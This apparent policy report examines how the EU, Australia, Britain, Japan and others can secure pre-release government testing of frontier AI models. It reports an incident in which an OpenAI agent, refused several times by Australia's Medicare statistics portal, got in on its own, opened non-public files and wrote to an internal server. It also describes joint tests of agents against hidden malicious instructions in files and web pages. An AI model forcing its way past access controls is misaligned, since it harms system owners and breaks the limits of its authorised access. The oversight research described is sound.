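The EU has some 450 million inhabitants and the strictest law in the sample, so it shows roughly how much a jurisdiction without a frontier developer can demand. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this category. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

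Articles 91 to 93 set out what officials can do:

- Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information, including the results of the developer's own tests.
- Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
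- Under Article 93 the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing to give access for an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines.

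On paper, this is deeper access than AISI has ever had by right, but it comes late. Schwab and colleagues describe the AI Office's powers as post-market supervision, and the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development work on a model before the developer places it on the market. The developer's own duty to evaluate starts earlier, and it must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. The Commission may therefore know that a powerful model is coming, but it can't normally insist on testing it before it goes on the market.

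The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to early access. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they place the model on the market, with some room for delay, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators beforehand. A developer can rely on the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but Schwab and colleagues point out that only a harmonised European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists yet for these models. A 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The most detailed rules in the sample therefore bind only the companies that chose to sign, and Meta declined to do so in 2025.

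Another weakness of laws that attach duties to market entry is that they have the least force over models that developers consider too dangerous to sell, which are the models a government most wants to test. The EU lost access to Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to take effect. Those powers might not have helped much even if they had been in force, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected organisations and had arguably never placed it on the European market.

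### Australia after the Medicare incident

Australia rejected mandatory testing less than a year before proposing it. In December 2025 the Labor government dropped ten planned guardrails after objections from business, particularly large technology companies. According to Region (2025), the guardrails would have required developers to test their systems and submit to third-party assessments. By July 2026 the government had a new plan for mandatory Australian AI Standards, with specific commitments on copyright and data centres, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The plan to legislate therefore predates the scandal that later led the government to add a safety regulator to it.

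In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medical services reached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. dpa's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* reports that the portal refused it access several times and that the agent eventually found its own way in. It could open non-public files and write data to an internal server. So far, investigators have found no sign that it took personal information. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion in August. It told the Australian authorities in September, in an email to a public mailbox.

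Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" while conceding that its direct effects were minor. The late notice did as much political damage as the intrusion. Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at parliamentary hearings in October that they currently choose whether to report such incidents, and that both welcomed a law that would oblige them to. Their support is evidence that developers will accept some legal duties after an embarrassing failure, but reporting an accident is a much smaller concession than giving a tester access to a model before its launch.

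A rapid review, led by the prime minister's department, produced 18 recommendations. They include deadlines for reporting misbehaviour by AI systems and a possible criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The government accepted all of them but has not released the full report. Albanese cited national security as the reason.

On 10 November Australian ministers announced six duties for frontier AI companies, which the law firm Piper Alderman lists in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". iTnews quotes the ministers as saying the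 duties would cover all frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia". This implies that companies that don't comply could be excluded from the market, though nobody has said that the regulator could order it.

Officials told Information Age that the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the staff would come from. The question is fair, because the institute has much less money than AISI, and a right to test is of little use to a government that can't test well.

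#### When the duty would start, and whether it would reach a model before release

El Balad's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة إلزامية وعقوبات على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Australian government intends to issue national AI standards by the end of 2026, but better-placed sources expect nothing binding until 2027. In *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, Austrade, the government's trade and investment agency, expects parliament to legislate the standards "early next year", and dpa also expects the bill early in 2027. Both dates could be right if the government settles the content of the standards before legislating, but that is a guess. The November announcement did not include a draft law, a start date or a threshold for which companies count as frontier developers.

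It is just as unclear whether Australia would get to test a model before release. The announcement says that security controls must cover "all stages of development and deployment", so at least one of the six duties would apply before release. The evaluation duty has no such wording. If parliament enacted it as announced, a company might satisfy it by giving testers access a month after release.

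The parliamentary committee on AI, which the government says its plan follows, had gone further. Its final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), proposes embedding evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities, who would see a model long before customers did. But the committee also suggests that laboratories training abroad could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. For an American model, that could leave Australia relying on tests by AISI or CAISSI, one of which depends on the US government's tolerance while the other has stopped publishing.

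The committee's explicit call for early access is narrower still. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that, in its October letter to Albanese, the committee asked that security agencies receive new models early as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. This condition only matters if companies want to train there. The committee itself notes that they see Australia's copyright rules as a barrier, and the government has refused to exempt them from those rules. Australia already has a non-binding memorandum with Anthropic, and the country's proposals so far would not clearly secure more early access than a developer might grant voluntarily.

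An early test might not have prevented the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't, which suggests that the agent was still in development. A tester who receives a nearly finished model a few weeks before launch is too late to prevent that kind of accident, which is an argument for the committee's embedded evaluators.

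### Britain considers a law

Britain has the opposite problem, since it has skilled testers but no legal right of access to models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It listed the lack of statutory powers over access among ten gaps in British law.

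The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment. That last power would amount to the fourth duty, a veto over release, and would exceed any power the EU has over a general-purpose model before it reaches the market.

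There are good reasons to keep the regulator separate from the testers, as Australia also plans to do. Developers are open with AISI because they find its help useful. A law could not easily compel that openness, and engineers would be more guarded with a tester who could block their launch. Separation would only partly solve this problem, because everyone involved would know that the regulator was basing its decision on AISI's findings.

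So far this is a proposal by backbench MPs. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August that Britain had announced no mandatory testing before deployment. In July, Narayan had told Parliament only that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

### How a developer can get round a duty

A company's simplest response to an unwelcome law is to stay out of the market. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. Users there go without the model, while the company still has it and most of its revenue.

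Exclusion can work in the state's favour, though. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. About four weeks later it restored the service, having added clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. Italy is a large market, and other European regulators were watching, so OpenAI risked losing more than Italian sales. The changes were also easy to make, since OpenAI did not have to alter the model or let anyone inspect it.

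A developer can also comply by launching later in the country that requires testing. Suppose Australia required a month of government testing before any release in Australia. A company could launch in the United States, give Australian testers the model the same day and release it in Australia a month later. Australian users would have some protection from a faulty product, but Australian hospitals and banks would have no warning, because an attacker in another country could use the model from the day of the US launch. For a government worried mainly about cyber-attacks, a testing requirement tied to the local launch date would miss most of the danger. The law would have to require testing before the first release anywhere, and a company with few Australian customers might prefer to leave the Australian market.

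#### The Brussels effect

Large markets sometimes escape this problem because companies adopt their rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A company will follow the strictest rule worldwide if that costs less than running two versions of its product. Data protection is the usual example. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data to satisfy the EU, and then had little reason to maintain a laxer system for other countries.

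Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI developers will apply EU rules worldwide. Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, with full risk assessments for European customers and minimal disclosure elsewhere. This is cheap because the model, the expensive part, is already built. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda had argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's code already apply to the model, so signatories will find it cheaper to adopt them as a global baseline than to customise a model for each market.

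Both arguments are plausible because they concern different duties. If a European evaluation leads a developer to retrain its model or strengthen a filter, the developer will probably ship the improved version everywhere, and Australia and Canada will benefit without doing anything. Reports to a regulator are easy to confine to one jurisdiction. Testing access is even easier to confine, because the developer can give one government a copy of the model and refuse another. Even a strong Brussels effect would therefore give mid-sized states outside the EU safer models but no warning of their own. To get that warning, they would need their own law or a joint one.

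#### Pressure from Washington

Developers can also ask their home government for help. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Ottawa dropped the tax two days later. A testing duty may provoke less anger than a tax because it takes no money from American companies. But it applies to technology that the US government now treats as a security matter, and US officials went to great lengths to control that technology in the summer of 2026.

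A mid-sized state's vulnerability to such pressure depends much more on its trade and defence ties with the United States than on the quality of its AI law. Canada sends most of its exports there. Australia exports much less to the United States but relies on it for defence. Either could write an excellent statute and still hesitate to enforce it during a dispute with Washington about steel or submarines.

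### Is the leverage real?

Leicht makes the most forceful case against this approach in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He thinks it "was always somewhat flawed" to use middle powers as a lever on American AI development and that the idea is now untenable. He argues that a foreign law works best the first time, when officials negotiate it quietly and companies build compliance systems before politicians notice. But AI and foreign regulation of American technology companies are now both prominent issues. If a rule becomes very burdensome, a developer can seek help from the US administration and use its own economic weight. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage the Europeans to carry on.

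He also argues that the attempt does harm. A government has limited leverage over Washington, and he would rather it used that leverage for the country's own interests than to make AI safer for the world. The attempt also lets American opponents of AI regulation dismiss such regulation as a European import. He wants safety advocates in these countries to work instead on defences against misuse and on the economic shock.

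Leicht calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice a very effective tool for implementing the AI Act. But he has doubts about what happens when enforcement starts to hurt, and about how much the resulting transparency adds to what California's Senate Bill 53 already requires.

Schwab and colleagues answer that nobody could yet test Leicht's claim, because existing surveys counted AI laws without recording what those laws required or whom they bound. They found that almost no mid-sized state has tried a binding duty on developers, so Leicht cannot point to a string of failures. But he could reasonably reply that governments with strong reasons to act have held back because they share his view of the chances of success. Schwab and colleagues also argue that states can close many gaps in their domestic law without waiting for an international agreement.

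Another reply is that Leicht is mainly criticising a different policy. He treats rules on market entry as rules on development whenever the market is too important to lose, and he objects to countries using national leverage for a global mission. A government that wants to test a model so that it can repair its own hospital networks first is pursuing the kind of narrow national interest he recommends. Its testing need not change how anyone in California trains a model. Early testing also fits his proposal for investment in defence rather well, although his warning about American retaliation still applies.

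Events since Leicht wrote count slightly against him. He expected governments to choose their disputes with Washington more carefully, but within weeks of learning about the Medicare intrusion, Australia, a close American ally, promised to regulate American developers and fine them. OpenAI responded by apologizing and supporting a reporting law. But Leicht's prediction is about enforcement, and Australia has so far only announced a policy. The first real test will come when a regulator in Canberra or Brussels demands a model that the developer or Washington does not want to hand over.

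The outcome will probably depend on which duty the regulator wants to enforce. Giving a competent institute two or three weeks of access, at the same time as American testers and under comparable security, would take some staff time and carry some risk for a developer. Many companies would accept that rather than ask the White House to start a trade dispute on their behalf. They would be less willing to accept a foreign veto over the release of an American model, and on that Leicht is very likely right.

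## Markets, data centres and supply chains as inducements

A government that has no law to compel a developer to allow testing, or doubts it could enforce one, can try to make agreeing to it more attractive. Governments buy software, approve building sites, fund research and decide when companies may copy books and music without permission. Developers want something from them in each of these roles.

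In the earlier bargaining example, the state had to add an inducement worth 7. A benefit counts towards the 7 only if the developer would lose it by refusing access. Even a large contract adds nothing to Britain's offer if Anthropic would win it anyway. The state also needs something left to offer next time, because developers decide on access separately for each model, often several times a year.

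### What governments can offer

A government contract brings a developer revenue and a customer whose name reassures other customers. In January 2026 DSIT, AISI's parent department, chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website. Anthropic says the assistant will start by helping people find work and training. According to DSIT, the government also uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in a tool called Consult, which takes minutes to sort public responses to consultations, a task that took officials weeks.

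Contracts leave the state with a fair amount of influence because they expire and a ministry can choose another supplier, though switching gets harder as staff come to rely on the product. But in Britain, Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 months after being chosen for GOV.UK. No published document made the GOV.UK work conditional on testing access, so DSIT had no agreed grounds for withdrawing the work.

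Procurement law also limits what a ministry can ask. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires the criteria for awarding a contract to relate to what the government is buying. A ministry can therefore insist on testing the assistant it is about to use, but it would struggle to justify marking down a bidder for keeping an unrelated, unreleased model from AISI.

Sites and power for data centres are probably the most valuable things a mid-sized state controls. AI developers need a lot of computing power, and planning permission and a grid connection can take years. The government has the most leverage before it approves a site. It can still change taxes or water rules afterwards, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but the AI developer may not own the buildings. For example, OpenAI's partner for a planned site in Sydney is NextDC, an Australian data-centre company, and higher taxes on the site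 could hurt NextDC before OpenAI.

A government could keep more leverage by approving a data centre site in stages. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each grant of access leaves the developer worse off by 4, and that permission for the whole site is worth 70 to it. Once the developer has that permission, it can avoid the loss of 4 by refusing the next test. If the government instead approved ten stages worth 7 each, each only after testing the developer's latest model, the developer would gain 3 each time it cooperated. After the tenth stage, the government would have nothing left to withhold. None of the agreements discussed below works this way.

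Research money mostly goes from developers to countries, not the other way around. Anthropic (2026) announced A$3 million in credits for using its models at four Australian research institutions, and up to US$50,000 in credits for each eligible start-up. A public grant on that scale would not influence a frontier developer's launch plans. Data might be a stronger inducement. Britain and Google DeepMind have agreed to identify datasets for AI research in fields such as fusion energy, and DeepMind wants to build a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. A state can't take back data that a company has already copied, but it can withhold later updates.

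Copyright exemptions are hard to bargain with. An exemption would let a developer train on a country's books, journalism and music without first negotiating licences. It matters most to a company that wants to train in that country, because national copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done abroad. Once the exemption is granted, the government has almost no leverage, because the company would keep the models it had already trained even if parliament repealed it. Authors and musicians would bear the cost, though they gain no more from early testing than anyone else does. Japan has little left to trade here because its copyright law has allowed companies to use most works for data analysis since 2019.

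Offering a welcoming base for offices gives a government the least bargaining power. Anthropic opened its first Asia-Pacific office in Tokyo in October 2025, the same week its chief executive met Japan's prime minister and signed an agreement with the country's AI safety institute. When announcing the opening, Anthropic also said its annualised revenue in the region had grown more than tenfold in a year. That growth is reason enough to open an office, whatever the government offers. A company can also leave when its lease ends, unless it has built up a research staff as large as DeepMind's.

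### Japan's procurement checks

Japan has the most developed rules for using government procurement to secure testing. Its guideline on government use of generative AI dates from May 2025, and a revised version took effect on 1 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI* (2026).

In Japan, an official planning a new AI system first assesses its risk by asking how much harm an error could do, who will use the system and whether a person will check its output. Japan's Digital Agency (2026) gives as one example a tool that answers emails without a human check, which counts as high-risk even if only one ministry uses it. Ministries report likely high-risk projects to an advisory board that Japan's AI Safety Institute helps to run. The institute's role there is to advise on how ministries use AI, which is separate from testing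 developers' unreleased models.

Officials then use two check sheets, one for procurement and one for contracts, when they write the specifications and negotiate with suppliers. They must also check safety and quality periodically once the system is in use, according to the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドラインについて* (2025). Schwab and colleagues found that the revised guideline requires verification before release and again after a major model update.

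"Release" here appears to mean the day a ministry's system goes live, when the underlying model may already have been on sale for months. The rules also exclude systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information and set no detailed requirements for AI agents, although testers might most want strict rules in these areas. Officials can relax individual checks for a trial project or a low-risk use.

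The guideline instructs officials on how to buy, so it binds only those who sell to the state. A company that refuses the checks loses the sale but faces no other penalty. The seller may not be the developer, since a ministry can buy a system from a cloud company that runs another company's model. The contract would then bind the cloud company, which can pass on only the information and access that the developer gives it.

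Still, Japan's method has an advantage over planning permission, because the ministry can make new requests with every major update. It could ask suppliers for new versions some weeks before their public launch. A developer would then weigh its sales to the Japanese government against the trouble and risk of early access. Those sales may not be enough to persuade a company that sells mainly to private customers.

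### What the agreements promise

Australia's memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, signed on 1 April 2026, covers both safety and investment. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) has nine operative clauses, and only clause 2.1 deals with government testers. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of capabilities and risks. It doesn't mention joint evaluations, access to models or testing before release, and it doesn't oblige Anthropic to hand over its own test results.

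Clause 2.2 covers expanding Anthropic's presence in Australia and working with Australian universities. Under section 3, the company's data on how people use its models will help to track AI's effects on mining, farming, health care and finance. Anthropic also recognises the need for more energy supply and transmission. Its undertaking to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres is one of the firmest in the document. Section 4 covers forecasts of infrastructure needs and the ambition to make Australia a "trusted regional hub". Section 5 deals with start-ups, skills, researchers' access to Anthropic's infrastructure and the use of AI in the public service.

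In a closing statement, the parties say they do not intend the memorandum to have legal effect. It gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and commits neither side to future arrangements. The Australian government has therefore ruled out, on paper, the most obvious ways of rewarding Anthropic for granting access.

Anthropic's announcement went further than the signed memorandum, which doesn't commit the company to joint evaluations. In the announcement, Anthropic promised to share its findings on models' capabilities and risks and to "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It said this mirrored its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments. A reader could easily conclude that Australia had won early access. *'Better world'*, an Australian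 Associated Press report by Wong and Shteyman, also described the evaluations as part of the agreement. The memorandum does allow the parties to make separate arrangements, so Anthropic may have agreed to joint evaluations elsewhere.

The table compares the Australian text with Britain's three agreements and Japan's two. The Japanese entries follow the official summaries in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) and *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026).

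| Agreement | Testing and information | Commercial terms | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | AISI and Anthropic will "continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks | AI in public services; supply chains; help for start-ups | Voluntary and not binding; no effect on procurement decisions |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Cooperation on risks, which "may include expanding the existing partnership" with AISI | Use of AI across government; possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Voluntary and not binding; no effect on procurement decisions |
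| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access to its frontier models" for AISI; joint research | Possible "Gemini for Government" offer; automated laboratories; science tools | Voluntary and not binding; lasts 36 months; no advantage or disadvantage in procurement |
| Japan–Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange of information and best practice on evaluation methods | None in the summary | Not stated in the summary |
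| Japan–OpenAI, May 2026 | Exchange of views on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity | None in the summary | Not stated in the summary |
| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's institute | Energy, data centres, start-ups and use by the public service | No legal effect; no preference in procurement, grants or regulation |

Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions access to models for AISI, and even there "priority" could mean being the first to get access on release day. DeepMind's London headquarters matters little here, because the company that signed the agreement is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

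Britain's wording is otherwise hardly stronger than Australia's. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) does not promise the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to any models. Yet AISI has tested several of Anthropic's models before release, and it had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight months before the memorandum was signed. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research agreement, made alongside a DSIT memorandum, as building on two years of collaboration that already included model testing. Because the British agreements describe relationships that already existed, Australia would not gain the same relationships by copying their wording.

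Anthropic broke no promise in its 2025 memorandum with Britain when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser, and puts "may" in front of most of its specific plans. The terms that matter are more likely to be in AISI's separate access agreements with the developers, which are not public in full.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, raised another objection when Australia signed. He told Wong and Shteyman that ensuring the safety of Anthropic's models alone "won't be good enough", and that Australia needed real funding more than a non-binding memorandum. An agreement with one willing company does little about other companies' models. The Medicare intrusion a few months later, for example, involved an OpenAI agent.

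### Australia's unused bargaining chips

By late September 2026 Australia had more to bargain with than in April. Two very large data centres awaited clearance, according to a Reuters report in Sowetan. OpenAI and NextDC had planned a 612-megawatt site in Sydney since December 2025, and Anthropic had a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt site in Queensland. OpenAI and Anthropic also still wanted the copyright exemption the government had refused them. OpenAI had just admitted to the Medicare intrusion and needed to repair its standing with ministers.

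There is no public evidence that Australian ministers tied either the data centres or the copyright exemption to testing access. New South Wales authorities had not yet received planning documents for the Sydney site, and the Queensland site needed approval from the state government and the Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the federal treasurer. Neither site was waiting because of a dispute about tests. The conditions under discussion were mainly about energy, water and payment for Australian content. Policy experts told Reuters that AI companies might have to help test public-facing websites, but that would protect the websites without giving officials access to a new model.

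The closest proposal came in October, when the parliamentary committee called for making early access a condition of training models in Australia. Ministers left this condition out of the duties they announced in November.

One difficulty is that the federal government wants the test results, but New South Wales and Queensland grant planning approval and want the jobs and investment. Planning conditions usually have to relate to the development itself. A limit on water use clearly does, but a court might strike down a condition requiring access to the next version of ChatGPT. Foreign investment review would suit the purpose better because the treasurer can consider the national interest and attach conditions to an approval. The Queensland project is subject to this review, but the conditions would bind the company that applied for approval, which could be an investor other than Anthropic.

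Abigail Boyd, a Greens member of the New South Wales parliament who chairs an inquiry into data centres, told Reuters that the state should consider the social harms of AI in its planning decisions on these sites. Experts quoted in the same report expected the Medicare incident to increase the importance of "social licence", the question of whether a company benefits the community it operates in. Such pressure could make an AI developer more cooperative in general, but it is too vague to secure access to a particular model on a particular date.

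Australia can also be selective about which projects it accepts. Economists expect its data-centre construction to be worth A$150 billion by 2030, and in March New South Wales backed 15 projects worth A$51 billion. If OpenAI withdrew, another tenant might well take its place, so Australia would lose less from a refusal than the size of the project suggests. The same boom helps AI developers, who could rent computing power from another company's Australian data centre without negotiating with a planning minister.

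A workable bargain would have to be narrower than "data centres for models". The treasurer could, for example, approve the first stage of a site and make later stages depend on a signed agreement with the AI Safety Institute that specifies the model version and the number of days of access. The institute would need enough staff to use the access, and Washington would have to allow it. The government would also need to decide whether it was prepared to lose the project, because a developer that suspected it was not would refuse the condition and wait.

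### Supply-chain leverage

Some mid-sized states control things the whole AI industry needs. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply most of the photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers need for those patterns. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use.

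Writers on AI safety and the influence of smaller states have proposed using these chokepoints. A government could restrict exports, or allow them only to buyers that accept conditions on how they develop AI. No government is known to have adopted the proposal, and there is no documented case of a state using supply-chain leverage to get testing access.

The threat would affect a developer only indirectly. ASML sells its machines to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes processors for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent computing power to OpenAI or Anthropic. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries, existing machines would keep making chips, so a shortage would take a long time to appear. It would then affect every developer, including any that had already let Dutch testers in. A memory shortage would appear sooner, but it would also affect every developer.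 The safety team that decides whether to send a model to The Hague or Seoul could do little about a dispute over chip exports.

The US government, by contrast, would react at once, because it treats advanced chips as a national security matter. Supply-chain leverage is therefore a way of bargaining with Washington. In principle it suits a situation like September 2026, when the obstacle was an American request to the developers. But American officials would find it hard to believe that a state would disrupt one of the world's most important industries to get a few weeks of early testing.

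The United States could also retaliate. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and Washington has used the American parts in foreign equipment to claim a say in where that equipment goes. Samsung and SK Hynix need American approval for equipment at their factories in China. Semiconductors make up about a fifth of South Korea's exports, and the country depends on American troops for its defence. So far, the pressure has mostly come from Washington, which persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

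Customers also look for other suppliers once a government has used a chokepoint. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running, while their government paid for domestic alternatives and companies found other sources. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Japanese suppliers lost some of their business because of the dispute, and Japan did not win the concession it wanted.

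A state would risk less by offering supply than by threatening to cut it off. In October 2025 OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix to increase the supply of memory chips for its data centres. If the South Korean government helped finance new factories, it could ask OpenAI to work with the country's safety institute in return. But the chips belong to Samsung and SK Hynix, which have good reason to sell to OpenAI without waiting for their government to negotiate over testing.

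### Does courting investment weaken the tester?

A government that wants investment from a developer may be reluctant to learn that the developer's model is dangerous. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* describes one way this could happen, in which officials who come to depend on a company's tools become more inclined to favour the company when they make policy. They could, for example, not ask for a model that the company would rather keep back, or delay a bill until after an investment announcement.

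Britain is especially exposed to this objection because a single department, DSIT, runs AISI, signs the agreements with developers and buys from them. When DSIT published its agreement with DeepMind in December 2025, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was in San Francisco promoting a technology deal with the United States. Fortune (2025) reports that the government credited that deal with helping to secure more than $32.4 billion of private investment in November alone, and that Google had promised £5 billion earlier in the year. Under the same deal, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States*, the two governments would promote AI exports and deepen the partnership between their testing institutes.

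The government can reply that all three British memoranda leave procurement decisions open, and that the one with DeepMind adds that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in future purchases. These terms protect rival bidders but don't cover testing. A minister could follow every purchasing rule and still press AISI to soften a finding about a model because its developer was about to announce a data centre.

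AISI's record of publishing unwelcome findings is a better reply, since the institute reported on bad behaviour by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while the government was working with both companies. Australia also refused the copyright exemption and announced legal duties for developers while it hoped to attract their data centres. Courting investment evidently doesn't always make a government timid. But Australian ministers were responding to a public scandal, which made being tough popular. A technical finding that only officials know about would be a harder test of their independence.

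The objection also weakens the case for trading investment for access. The more explicit the trade, the more a minister stands to lose if the tester's report offends the company. A government that wants both investment and access should let its institute publish without a minister's approval, and keep the officials who negotiate investments from seeing draft results. It should also secure the right to publish in the access agreement before it approves the data centre, while the developer still needs something from the government.

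## Agreements between governments: shared testing, trusted partners and joint demands

One country's data centres or government contracts are only a modest incentive for a frontier developer. Several governments could offer more together, and since 2024 they have tried several ways of working together. Their testing institutes exchange methods and results. Allies have asked the US government for access to models that it keeps from other foreigners. Groups of leaders have also published joint demands on the developers. These efforts, which politicians call international cooperation on AI safety, rarely give a government's testers access to a model before release.

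### The International Network and its joint tests

Ten members, including the United States, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety". The members' main joint work has been a series of tests.

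The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot before the first meeting. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on the same school mathematics problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records that Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American one was 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, the Americans scored the model more than nine points higher than the British did, largely because the Americans had put more work into their instructions for the model.

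If expert teams can disagree this much about a public model, a government can't rely on an ally's result without knowing how the ally obtained it. Governments therefore need common methods before one institute can test on behalf of several of them.

A second exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, not including the United States. The same nine ran the third exercise, on AI agents, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the Network's largest so far.

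Singapore led the part of the third exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents and received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't complete it, so these figures don't measure safety alone.

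Canada's team found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English. It thought this was because the models were weaker in Farsi and so worse at carrying out the attacker's orders, and it expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. A well-chosen speciality can contribute this kind of finding. A developer that looked only at the scores might have concluded that its safeguards worked better in Farsi.

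Britain led the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests. The tests used two openly released models and public hacking puzzles. Doubling the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at a far higher limit, so advice drawn from the joint exercise may not apply to the strongest models.

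None of the published exercises is known to have used an unreleased model. The only possible exceptions are the closed models in the third exercise, which Seah and colleagues identify only by letters. But Seah and colleagues cite the developers' statements about which languages those models support, so the models were probably commercial products.

The participants wanted to learn how to test agents, not to judge particular models, and public models are good enough for that. Membership therefore gives a small institute practice, shared tools and contacts, but not access to unreleased models. These benefits may make the institute more useful to a developer later.

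### Britain's agreements with the United States and Australia

Agreements between two governments can go further. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety. Their institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks, consider exchanging staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Their cooperation soon extended to unreleased models. Anthropic said the memorandum had allowed AISI to share its pre-release results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute that June, and by the end of the year the two institutes were testing unreleased models together.

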